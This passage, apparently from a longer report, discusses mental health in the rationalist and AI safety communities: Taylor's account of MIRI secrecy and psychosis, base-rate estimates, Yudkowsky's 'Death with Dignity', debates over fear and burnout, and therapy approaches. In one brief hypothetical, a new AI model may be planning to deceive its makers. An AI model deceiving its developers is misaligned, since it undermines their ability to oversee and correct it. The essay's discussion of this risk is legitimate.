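MIRI became much more secretive in 2017. Taylor recalled that researchers were told not to ask one another about their work, because anyone on a secret project would then have to admit it. People also discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog post about when human-level AI might arrive, saying that open discussion could speed it up. Taylor argued that someone who had heard for a year that a blog post might help destroy the world could easily come to believe that their private thoughts could do so too. The secrecy also made it harder to talk about the most worrying part of the job or to find out whether secrecy was necessary.

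Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied under *Occupational Infohazards* that, as he remembered it, researchers themselves had wanted to keep some projects private and anyone was free to publish their own work. Taylor remembered hearing the rule at a meeting and objecting to it. Both memories were more than four years old. Whoever is right, secrecy alone can't be enough to cause a breakdown, since plenty of government staff work under stricter rules for decades and stay well. They may find it easier to forget about work in the evening than someone whose friends all work on the same secret.

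Taylor's second cause was the spread of short timelines. Early in 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, and leaders at MIRI and CFAR came to expect it soon. When Taylor disagreed, someone in the community replied that Taylor must then be claiming better judgement than Yudkowsky. The forecast looks much less far-fetched in 2026 than in 2017, but a correct forecast can do as much psychological harm as a wrong one. A colleague who left MIRI when Taylor did, for roughly the same reasons, thought the uncertainty had been especially stressful. People they both respected had decided that the world would end soon, and had made their reasoning very hard for anyone else to check.

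There was also a belief that the fate of the world depended on a few unusual people. According to *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, MIRI's researchers hoped to work out a theory of safe AI before the rest of the world built dangerous AI, and thought they had an advantage because they were "actually trying". Taylor took on more and more responsibility, and eventually felt personally obliged to solve the problem. Soares accepted that Taylor had felt coerced, but didn't recognise the worldview. Soares thought researchers at the leading AI labs had more influence over the future than those at MIRI, and didn't expect MIRI's researchers to cause enormous harm by default. Soares had noticed the pressure on Taylor at the time and tried to relieve it, but admitted having failed.

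Taylor and Soares badly misunderstood each other in one conversation. Taylor remembered Soares claiming that all the pieces of a human-level AI had probably been discovered already, and suggesting that Taylor work out how to put them together. Soares remembered saying in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the pieces might already exist. Soares also used to recommend that researchers sketch a safe AI to find out where they were confused, and thought Taylor might have taken this exercise for a request to design a working one. Taylor corrected the post but still thought the original interpretation had been reasonable. Someone who already felt responsible for the world could have heard the remark as a frightening assignment, even if a more relaxed colleague might have soon forgotten it.

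The last cause was isolation from outsiders. Taylor spent most social time within the community, much of it on "debugging", in which people analysed one another's motives and mental blocks. Senior people usually debugged junior ones. Old friends and family didn't understand why the work seemed so important. Taylor also believed that leaders had discouraged contact with a well-known critic of MIRI. Soares denied ever stopping anyone from talking to anyone, but thought they had probably expressed a low opinion of the critic. Taylor had heard part of this second-hand and amended the post.

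Anna Salamon, who headed CFAR, conceded some of the broader criticism. In a comment that Taylor quotes, Salamon admitted to being more manipulative than they had let on and to hoarding information to keep more control over people. That is a serious admission about how CFAR was run, but it doesn't show that anyone became ill as a result.

Taylor's main evidence that the job contributed is that the delusions resembled the work. MIRI's researchers sometimes discussed AIs that might cause suffering on a vast scale, and Taylor became convinced of having created hell. But the content of delusions often comes from a person's surroundings, whatever caused the illness. An accountant who becomes psychotic may fear a tax investigation, for example. A MIRI employee who had never worked there at the same time as Taylor raised the same objection about secrecy, which might have entered the psychosis only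 because it was part of the job. The colleague who left with Taylor considered the talk of extreme suffering a red herring, and said that people at MIRI would have frowned on anyone who dwelt on it.

The timing points more strongly to the drug and the lost sleep than to the job, since the breakdown came straight after them and months after the job ended. However, Taylor reported trauma symptoms from earlier in 2017, so the job could have made a breakdown more likely without triggering it.

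### Scott Alexander's explanation and its corrections

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, offered a rival explanation in a comment on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. He argued that most of the people affected, and perhaps all of them, had links to a circle around a former head of MIRI who had become one of its harshest critics, or to an offshoot of that circle. According to Alexander, members taught that ordinary society was corrupt and traumatising, encouraged people to use psychedelics to free themselves from it, and discouraged those who became psychotic from seeking treatment. He said the circle recruited from friends of MIRI and CFAR, which would explain why the cases seemed to cluster around the two organisations.

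Readers found Alexander's comment persuasive. Taylor's post had a score above 200 before the comment appeared, but by December it had fallen to 61, while the comment had reached 382. Alexander had admitted that he lacked hard evidence for every point, and he later added an update after speaking to the former head, who disputed his account. The two agreed only that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalists' social network.

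Taylor's reply in *Occupational Infohazards* gave some good counter-evidence. Taylor had used psychedelics before getting to know the former head well. Two former MIRI employees had become psychotic without talking much to that circle. Friends had looked after Taylor at home for about a week, then decided on hospital while in contact with the former head, which is evidence against a blanket opposition to treatment. Two other people who had been psychotic and knew the former head said the former head was not the main cause. A third had become fixated on the former head after very little direct contact.

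But some of Taylor's evidence helped Alexander's case. The former head had suggested a medication that made the psychosis worse. Taylor also admitted writing more like a lawyer in order to protect a friend from blame.

One commenter suggested that the former head attracted people who were already prone to psychosis and unhappy with MIRI. If so, the circle would have had an unusual number of cases even if it harmed nobody. The same could be true of MIRI, which attracted people who took frightening ideas very seriously.

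By December, Alexander agreed with Taylor that the former head's ideas and psychedelics were "not the single unique cause", though they may have contributed. Alexander also apologised for any suggestion that Taylor's talk of "auras" while Taylor was still at MIRI had been a psychiatric emergency.

The most convincing explanation came from the colleague who had left MIRI with Taylor and who later helped during the breakdown. This colleague blamed a combination of an extreme burden of responsibility for the future, a paranoid and divided community, psychedelics, and Taylor's own predisposition, and thought none would have been enough alone. Every episode the colleague could remember from 2017 and 2018 had followed a drug trip that went on too long. Taylor largely agreed, and reported a family history of bipolar disorder but not of psychosis. This is one friend's judgement, but it explains why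 most people who heard the same ideas did not become psychotic.

Others reported much better experiences. One person who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI said that Taylor's experience was very unlike their own, but did not doubt that it was real. They also objected to treating the two organisations, or even CFAR alone, as a single environment. They would expect someone to enjoy spending 100 hours with some CFAR staff, but would want support available for anyone who spent that long with certain others. When a reader asked what share of curious graduate students would suffer in MIRI's environment as Taylor had, Taylor guessed 30% but said it was hard to say. Another reader proposed an anonymous staff survey, which would have been more informative, but neither organisation seems to have published one.

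### How many cases would chance produce?

About 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, according to the figure Taylor used. At that rate, about three people in a group of 100 would eventually have one, and Taylor knew of three cases among former MIRI staff. As Taylor recognised, this comparison makes MIRI look better than it should, because the three cases all happened between 2017 and 2021, while the 3% covers a whole lifetime.

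Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, so a rough correction is to assume that half of the lifetime risk falls between the ages of 20 and 35. The risk at those ages is then about 0.1% a year (1.5% ÷ 15), or 0.5% over five years. The group sizes below are guesses. The six cases in the wider circle are Taylor, the three other people in institutions, the person who went to jail and the former employee Taylor heard about later, assuming all were psychotic.

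| Group | Assumed size | Expected cases in five years | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who had worked at MIRI | 100 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Wider circle, narrowly defined | 300 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Wider circle, broadly defined | 1,200 | 6 | 6 |

If MIRI had had 100 past and present staff, the probability of three or more cases by chance alone would be about 1 in 70. This is suggestive, but people are discussing MIRI because it had a cluster. Among 300 organisations of that size with young staff, about four would have three or more cases by chance. The calculation also leaves out drug use and family history. Nobody has made the fairer comparison with people of the same age who take psychedelics about as often.

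For the wider circle, the result depends almost entirely on who counts as a member. Six cases among 300 people would be alarming, but six among 1,200 would be about what one would expect in any group that size. Taylor didn't define the circle precisely enough to determine which size is closer.

### When one circle supplies the job, the home and the friends

Secrecy and long hours are easier to bear for someone who can leave. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an article for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan asked why the rationalist community had produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which had done serious harm. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been connected to such groups. Brennan is also a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and clients. They probably spoke more frankly than they would have to a stranger,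 but they weren't a neutral sample.

One of the groups was Leverage Research, an independent organisation whose researchers lived together, mostly dated and socialised with each other, and spent long sessions examining each other's minds. Leverage handled their meals, transport and mail, and helped when the sessions brought on a mental health crisis. This help may have been kind, but the researchers' connections with outsiders faded, and some found themselves helpless after they left.

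A researcher who is dependent in this way might rent a room from their manager and confide in a colleague who acts as an unofficial therapist. After a serious argument with the manager, they could lose their job, their home and most of their friends in the same week, so they are likely to put up with a lot. They will also struggle to find out whether the manager is being unreasonable, because everyone they might ask depends on the manager too.

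Brennan therefore advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends who aren't rationalists, and to be cautious about joining a demanding group if they have nowhere else to go. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor similarly recommends having more than one source of information outside the scene and consulting an outsider, such as a therapist, about persistent sleep problems.

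But dependence doesn't explain everything. Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the groups' beliefs were the main cause of the damage and isolation made it worse. One man accused of murder in connection with a violent rationalist offshoot seems to have had little contact with it beyond reading its leader's blog. Even within Leverage, research groups with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, were healthier than those that spent up to ten hours at a time analysing their members.

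CFAR also worked on people's minds, but Brennan thinks it never became nearly as harmful as Leverage. CFAR's staff mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour and dropped those that didn't seem to help. Taylor originally argued that most of what went wrong at Leverage also happened around MIRI and CFAR. Brennan's description of CFAR suggests that comparison is too strong, even though CFAR sometimes blurred the lines between teaching, management and therapy.

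### What members gained

A close community can also be very good for people. A member of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, told Brennan that he arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed. Believing that the future depended on his efforts helped him get out of bed and learn to program. He thought people would eventually burn out on that kind of motivation, but he became less depressed and now works as a programmer. The house gave him a home, friends and a purpose together, which is the arrangement Brennan warns about, but he also gained a skill that other employers would pay for, which would make it easier to leave.

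Taylor also credited MIRI with some of their best research, good friends and a better career, and did not regret choosing it over Google. Shared housing helped during the breakdown, because a housemate heard Taylor walking around at night and told friends that Taylor hadn't slept. But the friends had no special training, and Taylor found being watched by them frightening. Taylor later thought the decision to go to hospital had been reasonable. Anyone who has gone several nights without sleep and developed terrifying new beliefs needs urgent medical care, even if friends are looking after them.

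Some people also have little support outside the community. Brennan points out that many transgender members have lost contact with their families, and that a group that accepts them can feel like a refuge. Telling them to rely less on it won't help much until they have support elsewhere.

The useful part of the advice is probably that people should be able to lose one kind of support without losing the others. Friends can share a house if none of them manages another, and colleagues can be close if each has a therapist who doesn't know the others. Short residencies in Berkeley now provide housing, income, an office and a social life together for a few months. Their fixed end date limits participants' dependence on them, although those who have given up a home elsewhere may still find it hard to leave early.

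Brennan also reports that one interviewee suspected rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, and that their troubles are just more interesting to read about. This can't be tested with ten interviews that include no comparison with other groups, such as churches or start-ups.

### What changed afterwards

The documented changes are modest. In the discussion of *Occupational Infohazards*, Soares admitted that a MIRI blog post about OpenAI had been more positive than their real opinion, and resolved to speak candidly as an individual instead of writing in the organisation's voice. Soares had also learned that vivid talk of catastrophe might trigger psychotic episodes in predisposed people, and saw this as a good reason to choose milder examples. Taylor reported that Salamon had been discussing CFAR's past problems and how to avoid repeating them, but doubted that Salamon could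 fix the community alone.

MIRI announced in 2020 that the research it began in 2017 had made limited progress and that it was considering a change of strategy. Taylor's first post came a year later, so it can't have caused this. There is no evidence about whether staff became healthier after any of these changes. By the spring of 2022 the community had moved on to arguing about Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post and how much despair was warranted.

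In 2025 Brennan was still asking rationalists to be realistic with newcomers about their chances of a job in AI safety, and to stop treating people's lives as pointless if they couldn't get one.

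## "Death with Dignity" and the argument over how much fear is warranted

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, posted on LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He wrote that because survival was out of reach, people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The post drew more than 500 comments, many of them about psychology rather than the forecast. People who accepted the terrible odds disagreed about whether dignity, hope or fear would help them live with those odds and keep working.

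### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky thought that MIRI had failed and that nobody else had a plan that would work in time. He imagined a researcher who finds signs that a new model may be planning to deceive its makers. The researcher doesn't know how to fix the problem, the evidence is uncertain and competitors are close behind, so the managers carry on. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected another company to build the fatal system about a year later.

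Yudkowsky gave no exact probability, but joked that doubling humanity's chances would take them "from 0% to 0%". Odds that low can make it hard to stay motivated. Someone might work very hard to raise the chance of survival from 40% to 50%, but see little point in raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Yudkowsky's solution was to count progress on a different scale. He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival, which for a probability *p* is log₂(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Each extra unit, or bit, doubles the odds. A small improvement to a tiny chance can therefore earn as much dignity as a large improvement to a good one:

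| Chance of survival | After one more bit of dignity | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

The scale gives a pessimist something achievable to aim for, but the number of lives a project can be expected to save depends on the last column. Yudkowsky took this into account when deciding how hard to work. He had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed closer to 50%, knowingly burning himself out to some degree. Now that he thought the odds were much worse, he was taking some time partly off.

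Yudkowsky's two main objections to relying on hope were that people who invest all their emotion in survival will probably be disappointed, and that they may start to deceive themselves. A researcher might assume that rival companies will cooperate, because otherwise everyone is dead anyway, and then make another convenient assumption for the same reason. Five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, have only about a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵) of all being true. The researcher would then be planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist, and would be badly placed to use any real luck.

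*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* restates the reasoning as a choice between an easier goal and a false but hopeful belief. People who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, and it is hard to change one's psychology. Adopting the easier goal distorts their thinking less.

Yudkowsky also wanted to discourage desperate schemes. He argued that lying or breaking other ethical rules to save the world would not save it. He advised against panicking in public, but did not object to a breakdown in private or with a trusted friend.

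The date led some readers to ask whether the post was a joke. Yudkowsky endorsed a clarification that only the title and the final answer were meant as jokes. MIRI had not adopted dying as a strategy, and in the final answer Yudkowsky was only pretending that the rest of the post was an April Fool's joke.

Readers reacted very differently. One wrote that learning how little anyone knew about solving the problem had finally convinced them to work on it. Another couldn't understand why people were upvoting something that would make them neither happier nor more productive. These comments show that the same message can motivate one person and discourage another, though not which reaction was more common.

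### Playing to win

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but found the name depressing, because most people associate "dying with dignity" with terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. Ladish preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly does better to work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as if one of them will turn up. Limiting the damage may be tempting, but it usually just means losing more slowly.

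Ladish knew this could encourage the wishful thinking Yudkowsky had warned about. In a card game the player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive AI. Ladish therefore suggested spending much of one's time looking for outs, such as new alignment methods or policies that would allow more time. One commenter was still unconvinced, and thought a player who doesn't know all their outs should concentrate on learning more about the game.

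Alex Turner, who later left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, had a different objection to dignity as a motive. He thought people would make better plans if they aimed to succeed, even when they knew they would probably fail. If your mother were starving inside a professionally locked vault, you would plan better by looking for a way to get her out than by looking for a dignified attempt at opening the door. People who only want to have done their best can satisfy themselves too easily, like someone who spends their last dollar on a lottery ticket and considers that a serious attempt to get rich.

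By Yudkowsky's definition, the equivalent of a lottery ticket would earn almost no dignity, because it would barely change humanity's odds of survival. But Turner's worry is reasonable, because nobody can measure those odds accurately enough to keep score, so people would have to award themselves the points.

Turner also objected to giving up and going home to spend the remaining years with family. Many things that would help in a hopeful world would also help in a nearly hopeless one, such as training researchers, learning new skills and building a community with close friendships. Turner didn't mean that people should work longer hours, and asked struggling readers not to use guilt to drive themselves harder.

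*Success without dignity* questions the forecast itself. It describes how humanity might get through with fairly simple safety measures and not much competence, though it admits that many people will find this picture vague and wishful. If it is right, the situation isn't close to hopeless, so people don't need a special way to motivate themselves.

None of these replies included evidence about what keeps people working for years. Ladish and Turner described what motivated them, and both acknowledged that other people might be different. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues suggested that readers try several attitudes and keep the one that worked, which is probably the best anyone can do without a study. Yudkowsky seems to doubt that his own approach will work for others. In the later post *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he wrote that he copes by disliking drama and remembering that the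 end of the world is not about him, but he didn't expect a fuller explanation to help.

### Is it a mistake to be calm?

People who are afraid all the time sometimes believe that they ought to be. Rodriguez (2026) describes the intuition: if the world is on fire, someone who feels calm can't have taken the situation in. The argument has three steps:

1. The danger is vast.
2. A person's feelings should match the size of the danger.
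3. Therefore, anyone who feels calm is making a mistake.

In *On Living in an Atomic Age*, an essay about nuclear weapons, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1948) cast doubt on the first step. He told readers that even before the atomic bomb was invented, they and everyone they loved were going to die, and that scientists had merely added one more way to die early. If the bomb was going to come, he wrote, people should be working, teaching, bathing their children or playing tennis when it did. National Catholic Register's *C.S. Lewis' Advice for How to Live as a Christian* quotes another passage, in which Lewis welcomes the bomb as a reminder of the kind of world people had always lived in.

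This is good advice about how to spend an evening, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. A 30-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years. A further 10% chance of AI killing everyone in that time would make the total risk about eleven times as high. Unlike ordinary deaths, extinction would also prevent anyone from being born afterwards. Lewis also expected an afterlife, which many AI researchers do not. The first step is hard to deny for someone whose estimate is close to those common in the field.

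The second step is much weaker. Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI during the dispute with Jessica Taylor, had argued against it in an earlier essay. He compared mood to a gauge of grimness with perhaps seven settings, or twelve on a good day. Such a gauge could not track the state of a world with billions of people in it, because it would either stay at the maximum for life or jump about in response to distant events. Soares thought a grim mood was useful for getting through a difficult task, but that people should let it go when they could rest, and that someone determined to change a terrible world could still enjoy a picnic.

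People who claim to match their fear to the danger don't seem to do so consistently. If they did, lowering an estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 20% would make them a fifth less afraid. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg pointed out that most alarming news about AI only reminds people of something they already expected. A headline can therefore terrify a researcher without changing any of their estimates, because it draws their attention to the danger.

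A few days after a loved one's death, a person may eat breakfast without thinking about it and then cry all afternoon, and nobody would say they had forgotten or misunderstood the death. Greenberg thinks strong emotions come in waves because people couldn't function if they felt them constantly. Similarly, feeling calm for an hour doesn't prove that someone has failed to grasp the risk from AI.

A more modest version of the second step seems right. Fear is a reasonable response to a real danger, and a person who says there is a 25% chance of catastrophe but has never felt anything about it may not quite believe the number. But fear can be reasonable without anyone having a duty to feel it all the time.

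### Where would you set the dial?

Some people will accept all this and still be reluctant to give up their fear because they think it makes them work. Greenberg offered them a thought experiment from David Burns, who helped popularise cognitive behavioural therapy. They imagine a dial that sets how much fear they feel, then decide whether to leave it where it is, turn it down to zero or choose something in between.

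Rodriguez had just said that constant fear still seemed like the correct response, but immediately wanted to turn it down a long way, though not to zero. Burns had noticed that patients sometimes resist treatment because they think the therapist wants to remove an emotion completely. The dial lets them keep as much of the emotion as they think is useful.

Choosing a level of fear out of 10 also forces people to say what the fear is for. An engineer might decide that 3 is enough to make them check a security setting twice before a launch. At three in the morning, when there is nothing to check, an 8 only keeps them awake. The best level might be different an hour later.

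The thought experiment shows what a person would choose, but that may not settle what they think they owe. A parent might refuse a pill that would stop them grieving for a child, even if it would make them more productive, because the grief is part of their love. Someone could feel the same way about humanity and leave the dial high. But they would then have to defend the fear as a form of loyalty, and could no longer claim that it was simply the accurate or most effective response.

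Greenberg is confident that constant fear makes people less effective. He compares them to an athlete who trains at full intensity every day and gets injured. The comparison is plausible, but he cites no study of people working on existential risk. Some people in the field may do good work while frightened for a few months, and the comparison is more convincing when the fear lasts several years.

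Being less afraid doesn't require optimism. Greenberg recommends accepting that catastrophe is possible while still trying to prevent it, and gives the example of a patient who will probably die within a year but does everything that might improve their chances. Ladish had used a terminally ill patient to illustrate giving up, but Greenberg's example is quite close to what Yudkowsky meant by dignity.

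### Working for the worlds where effort matters

Rodriguez has another way of dealing with hopelessness. There may be worlds in which AI turns out safe, or humanity is lost, whatever anyone does. Rodriguez tries to let go of these and act for the worlds where effort can make a difference.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that humanity is safe anyway, a 20% chance that it is lost anyway and a 30% chance that the outcome is open. Suppose also that a large research effort would raise the chance of survival from 40% to 50% if the outcome is open.

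| Kind of world | Probability | Contribution to survival without the effort | Contribution with the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe anyway | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lost anyway | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Open | 30% | 12% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 62% | 65% |

The effort raises humanity's overall chance by three percentage points. A person choosing between two research projects can ignore the first two rows, because neither project changes them, so the project that helps more in the open worlds is also better overall. This differs from the wishful thinking Yudkowsky criticised, as long as the person remembers that the open worlds have only a 30% chance of being real.

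The method gives someone who feels hopeless a reason to start work without requiring them to believe that success is likely. Greenberg added that certainty of doom is overconfident, and that anyone who is less than certain has something to work for. His argument is logically sound but may not motivate people much. If only 1% of worlds were open, the same research effort would add a tenth of a percentage point, and Yudkowsky invented dignity points because numbers like that don't inspire people.

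It can also make guilt worse. If 3,000 people shared the three-point gain equally, each would add 0.001 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving 80,000 of the eight billion people alive. Spread over 10,000 hours of work, that comes to eight lives an hour, and a person who does this sum may find it hard to take time off, even to watch a film. The sum is misleading because it treats every hour as equally useful. An exhausted researcher's sixtieth hour of the week may add nothing, or lead to a mistake that takes two hours to fix.

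People should also avoid planning the rest of their lives around the open worlds, which make up only 30% of the possibilities in this example. Humanity survives in 65% of cases, and in most of those a 30-year-old will be glad to have looked after their health and, if money still matters, paid into a pension. In the worlds that are lost anyway, time with friends and family may be the most valuable thing a person could have had.

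None of this removes grief. Even after the research effort, there is still a 35% chance of losing everything, and Rodriguez feels sad about the worlds that nobody could have saved. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes the same sadness in a new parent who can't promise their daughter an adolescence. The child's mother wrote her a letter hoping that they could at least give her a good childhood. The guide treats what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel as separate questions. Thinking about the open worlds mostly answers the question of what to do, and parents who know what work to do may still grieve.

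### Does hopelessness cause burnout?

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, an EA Forum post, argues that burnout and depression among people in the field usually come from a lack of hope rather than from overwork. In its account, people become miserable when they work on something they expect to fail, especially if they also expect the failure to kill them. As evidence, the post mentions people who took weeks or months off and came back with the same problem.

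If this is right, a holiday is the wrong treatment. The post suggests first asking whether the work has a realistic chance of helping, and switching to something else if it doesn't. People whose work is a worthwhile long shot could choose projects they enjoy for their own sake, spend a few minutes a day imagining success and spend more time with hopeful people.

The 2026 survey gives the claim only limited support. Burnout was reported by 59% of respondents, but only 29% ticked hopelessness or depression. Even if everyone in the smaller group also reported burnout, they would make up just under half of the burned-out respondents (29 ÷ 59), which makes it hard to call hopelessness the usual cause.

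The comparison is inconclusive. Someone could have burned out from hopelessness three years ago and since recovered their hope, and the most hopeless people may have left the field before the survey. But the survey doesn't prove that overwork caused the burnout either, because the most common complaint, difficulty switching off (68%), can affect someone who works 35 hours a week and worries for the rest of their waking hours.

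Another possibility is that people burn out when their effort stops producing anything they can see or enjoy. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed this, but admitted to having no citation. The idea fits the job demands–resources model, in which feedback and recognition protect people from exhaustion and cynicism. This kind of burnout differs from hopelessness about AI, so an optimist could burn out after a year of rejected papers, while a pessimist with good colleagues and regular small successes might be fine. An employer could find out which problem a person has by asking whether they would feel better after good news about their own project or only after good news about AI in general.

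Hopelessness is also a symptom of depression, as *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* acknowledges. The post suggests asking whether you feel hopeless about most things or only about AI safety, and whether the hopelessness and the low mood came and went together. These questions are sensible, but they can't rule out depression. A depressed researcher may feel hopeless about work first because they spend most of the day thinking about it. The post's advice that medication is unlikely to fix hopelessness could therefore put someone off a treatment they need. A person who has felt hopeless for weeks should see a doctor, urgently if they have thoughts of suicide, whether or not they have decided if their fears about AI are justified. Greenberg notes that depressed people often improve by returning to ordinary activities, even while they still think nothing matters.

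### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

Some sceptics think the field has a problem with fear that goes beyond how individuals cope. In mid-2025 Valentine, who had joined the rationalist community in 2011, published *Consider chilling out in 2028*, which asked the community to pause and rethink its focus on doom if 2028 arrived and the situation felt much as it did in 2025. People would agree in advance on when to reconsider, because they might be tempted to carry on regardless once that time came.

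Valentine's parents remembered warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and had seen later panics about overpopulation, the millennium bug and the end of the Mayan calendar. Valentine accepted that AI posed a real problem but suspected that something else was making people so desperate about it. Perhaps some had suffered very early in life and were expressing that pain through fears about the world. These people would feel heard but not comforted when others agreed that the situation was horrifying, so the alarm would keep growing.

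This is speculation, as Valentine more or less admitted, and it would be hard to test. A related story from Valentine's life is easier to believe. At a retreat around 2015, Valentine was explaining to a facilitator how humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator didn't follow all of it, but said Valentine seemed upset and offered a hug. Valentine cried and felt better. The distress needed attention whether or not the argument was correct.

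Valentine also had a practical objection to fear that doesn't depend on the theory about childhood. Frightening people makes sense if their house is on fire and they can get out in a few minutes. If the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, frightening them leaves them exhausted and in the same danger. Valentine thought the community had relied on fear for about twenty years, and that frightened people had found it easier to justify deceit and contempt for outsiders. Valentine wanted the community to develop a shared picture of a good future to work towards.

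Critics mostly objected to the date. One replied that the people they knew with fairly short timelines tended to expect transformative AI between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would be consistent with about 80% of forecasts. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a fifth of that risk falls before 2028, reaching 2028 without a catastrophe should lower their estimate only to about 21% (20 ÷ 95), which would be a poor reason to abandon a career. Valentine hadn't realised that many forecasts were so late, and another critic came to believe that Valentine no longer supported the 2028 policy.

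The critic who had pointed to the 2032–2037 forecasts also expected AI progress to keep accelerating, and so far it has. By December 2026, AI was far more capable than when Valentine wrote, so the condition that 2028 feel "basically like it does today" already looks unlikely to be met. Valentine might answer that the theory predicted increasingly alarming news without a catastrophe. But people who expect a catastrophe in 2033 would predict the same thing, so such news can't be used to tell which of them is right. Faster progress also doesn't make it healthier to be frightened for years.

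One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, commented that they had sincerely believed in the short timeline, but had since moved their estimate back by about a year and found the change "really nice, psychologically". This suggests that forecasts affect how some people feel. Another commenter said they would have worked about equally hard with five years less or fifteen years more, and blamed their past burnout mainly on the places they had worked and their own psychological mistakes.

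Several readers asked why anyone should wait until 2028 to worry less. One had taken about a decade to get over the despair of learning about existential risk and was now happier and more productive. Another suggested relaxing more now and working harder as the end gets closer, except for people who think it is less than two years away. That exception covers many of the people under the most strain, including those at Anthropic who told Jacob Coxon that the next year or two would be crunch time for humanity.

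## What therapists see and do when the feared event is plausible

Valentine felt better after a hug from a facilitator who hadn't followed the whole argument. Therapists with clients in AI safety are often in a similar position, because they have to help the client without being able to establish whether AI will kill everyone.

### What therapists describe

In 2023 a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety described six patterns, using examples of clients with their details changed. An engineer quit an anti-ageing start-up, believing that AI would either kill everyone or cure ageing by itself, and had begun to wonder whether flossing was worthwhile. An anxious newcomer couldn't bear not knowing whether there was one year left or five, and felt worse when another therapist treated the fear as irrational. A researcher who lived far from any AI safety hub had made the work his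 whole identity, but his family didn't much care about it.

The other three clients had trouble with work or with other people's opinions. A student who was working harder than ever burned out without realising it, then became depressed because he could no longer work. A graduate felt so intimidated by everyone else's credentials that he could hardly start applying, and took an ordinary job after a string of rejections. An academic found the arguments for existential risk convincing but kept doubting them because some leading scientists thought they were silly. Only the first two problems come directly from the prospect of catastrophe, and the last may just be ordinary doubt.

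The therapists Rodriguez consulted for the 2026 80,000 Hours interview said that people often feel elated at first, because they have learned something important that few others know and have a chance to help. A constant, low-level sense of emergency follows, and they check the news compulsively and feel unable to slow down. After some years, many alternate between working flat out and collapsing, and some decide that nothing they do matters. The therapists said these clients can also become isolated from relatives who think they have joined a cult, and from friends in the field who disagree with them about timelines or working for an AI company.

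Hannah Boettcher, a clinical psychologist who mainly treats people trying to do good with their careers, gave a calmer account in an interview by Rodriguez, Moore and Harris (2023), *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges*. Many of her clients thought there was a real chance of an existential catastrophe in their lifetimes, but this was not often their main reason for coming to therapy. They tended to set the thought aside, which she considered healthy in some cases. Her clients worked on a wider range of causes than the 2026 therapists' clients did. AI also advanced a great deal in the three years between the interviews.

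These are all clinical impressions from therapists who published no counts and see only people who seek help. The sequence from excitement to collapse may be typical of people who end up in therapy, while others may go from excitement to a steady job. A therapist who ran a workshop on existential risk and mental health in 2024 also noticed that clients in this field rarely felt their lives lacked purpose, a common problem among the therapist's other clients.

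### Why weighing the evidence can fail

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured therapy that treats distress by working on thoughts and behaviour. In one standard exercise, the client writes down a frightening thought and lists the evidence for and against it. Greenberg's example is someone who concludes from an unanswered text that a friend no longer likes them. The exercise often helps because the thought turns out to be exaggerated.

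An AI researcher has probably spent far more time on the evidence about AI than their therapist has. If the researcher puts the chance of extinction at 25%, a therapist who disputes that figure may lose the argument and make the fear seem even better founded. Even a therapist who wins might only lower the estimate to 15%, which is still terrifying. Assuming from the start that the fear is irrational may leave the researcher feeling more alone, as happened to the anxious newcomer.

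The exercise can still help with the same client's other thoughts. A researcher who thinks "Everyone else here works every weekend" can check by asking three colleagues. "If I stop at six, people will die" also tends to look weaker when written down. The difficulty is mostly with the forecast itself, and a therapist can leave that unchallenged without endorsing it.

Boettcher often uses acceptance and commitment therapy, in which clients learn to have a painful thought or feeling without obeying it or trying to get rid of it. One technique is defusion, which means noticing a thought as a thought and then deciding whether to act on it. If a client at a concert starts thinking about extinction, Boettcher suggests acknowledging the reminder, promising to think about AI tomorrow and going back to the song. The thought may well be true, but the client can't do anything about AI during the song.

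Therapists have some reason to work on how people think about a threat as well as on what they believe. Gebhardt (2025) found that people who were more distressed about the environment also ruminated and catastrophised more. That doesn't show which came first, since distress can also make people ruminate.

### Checking that keeps the fear alive

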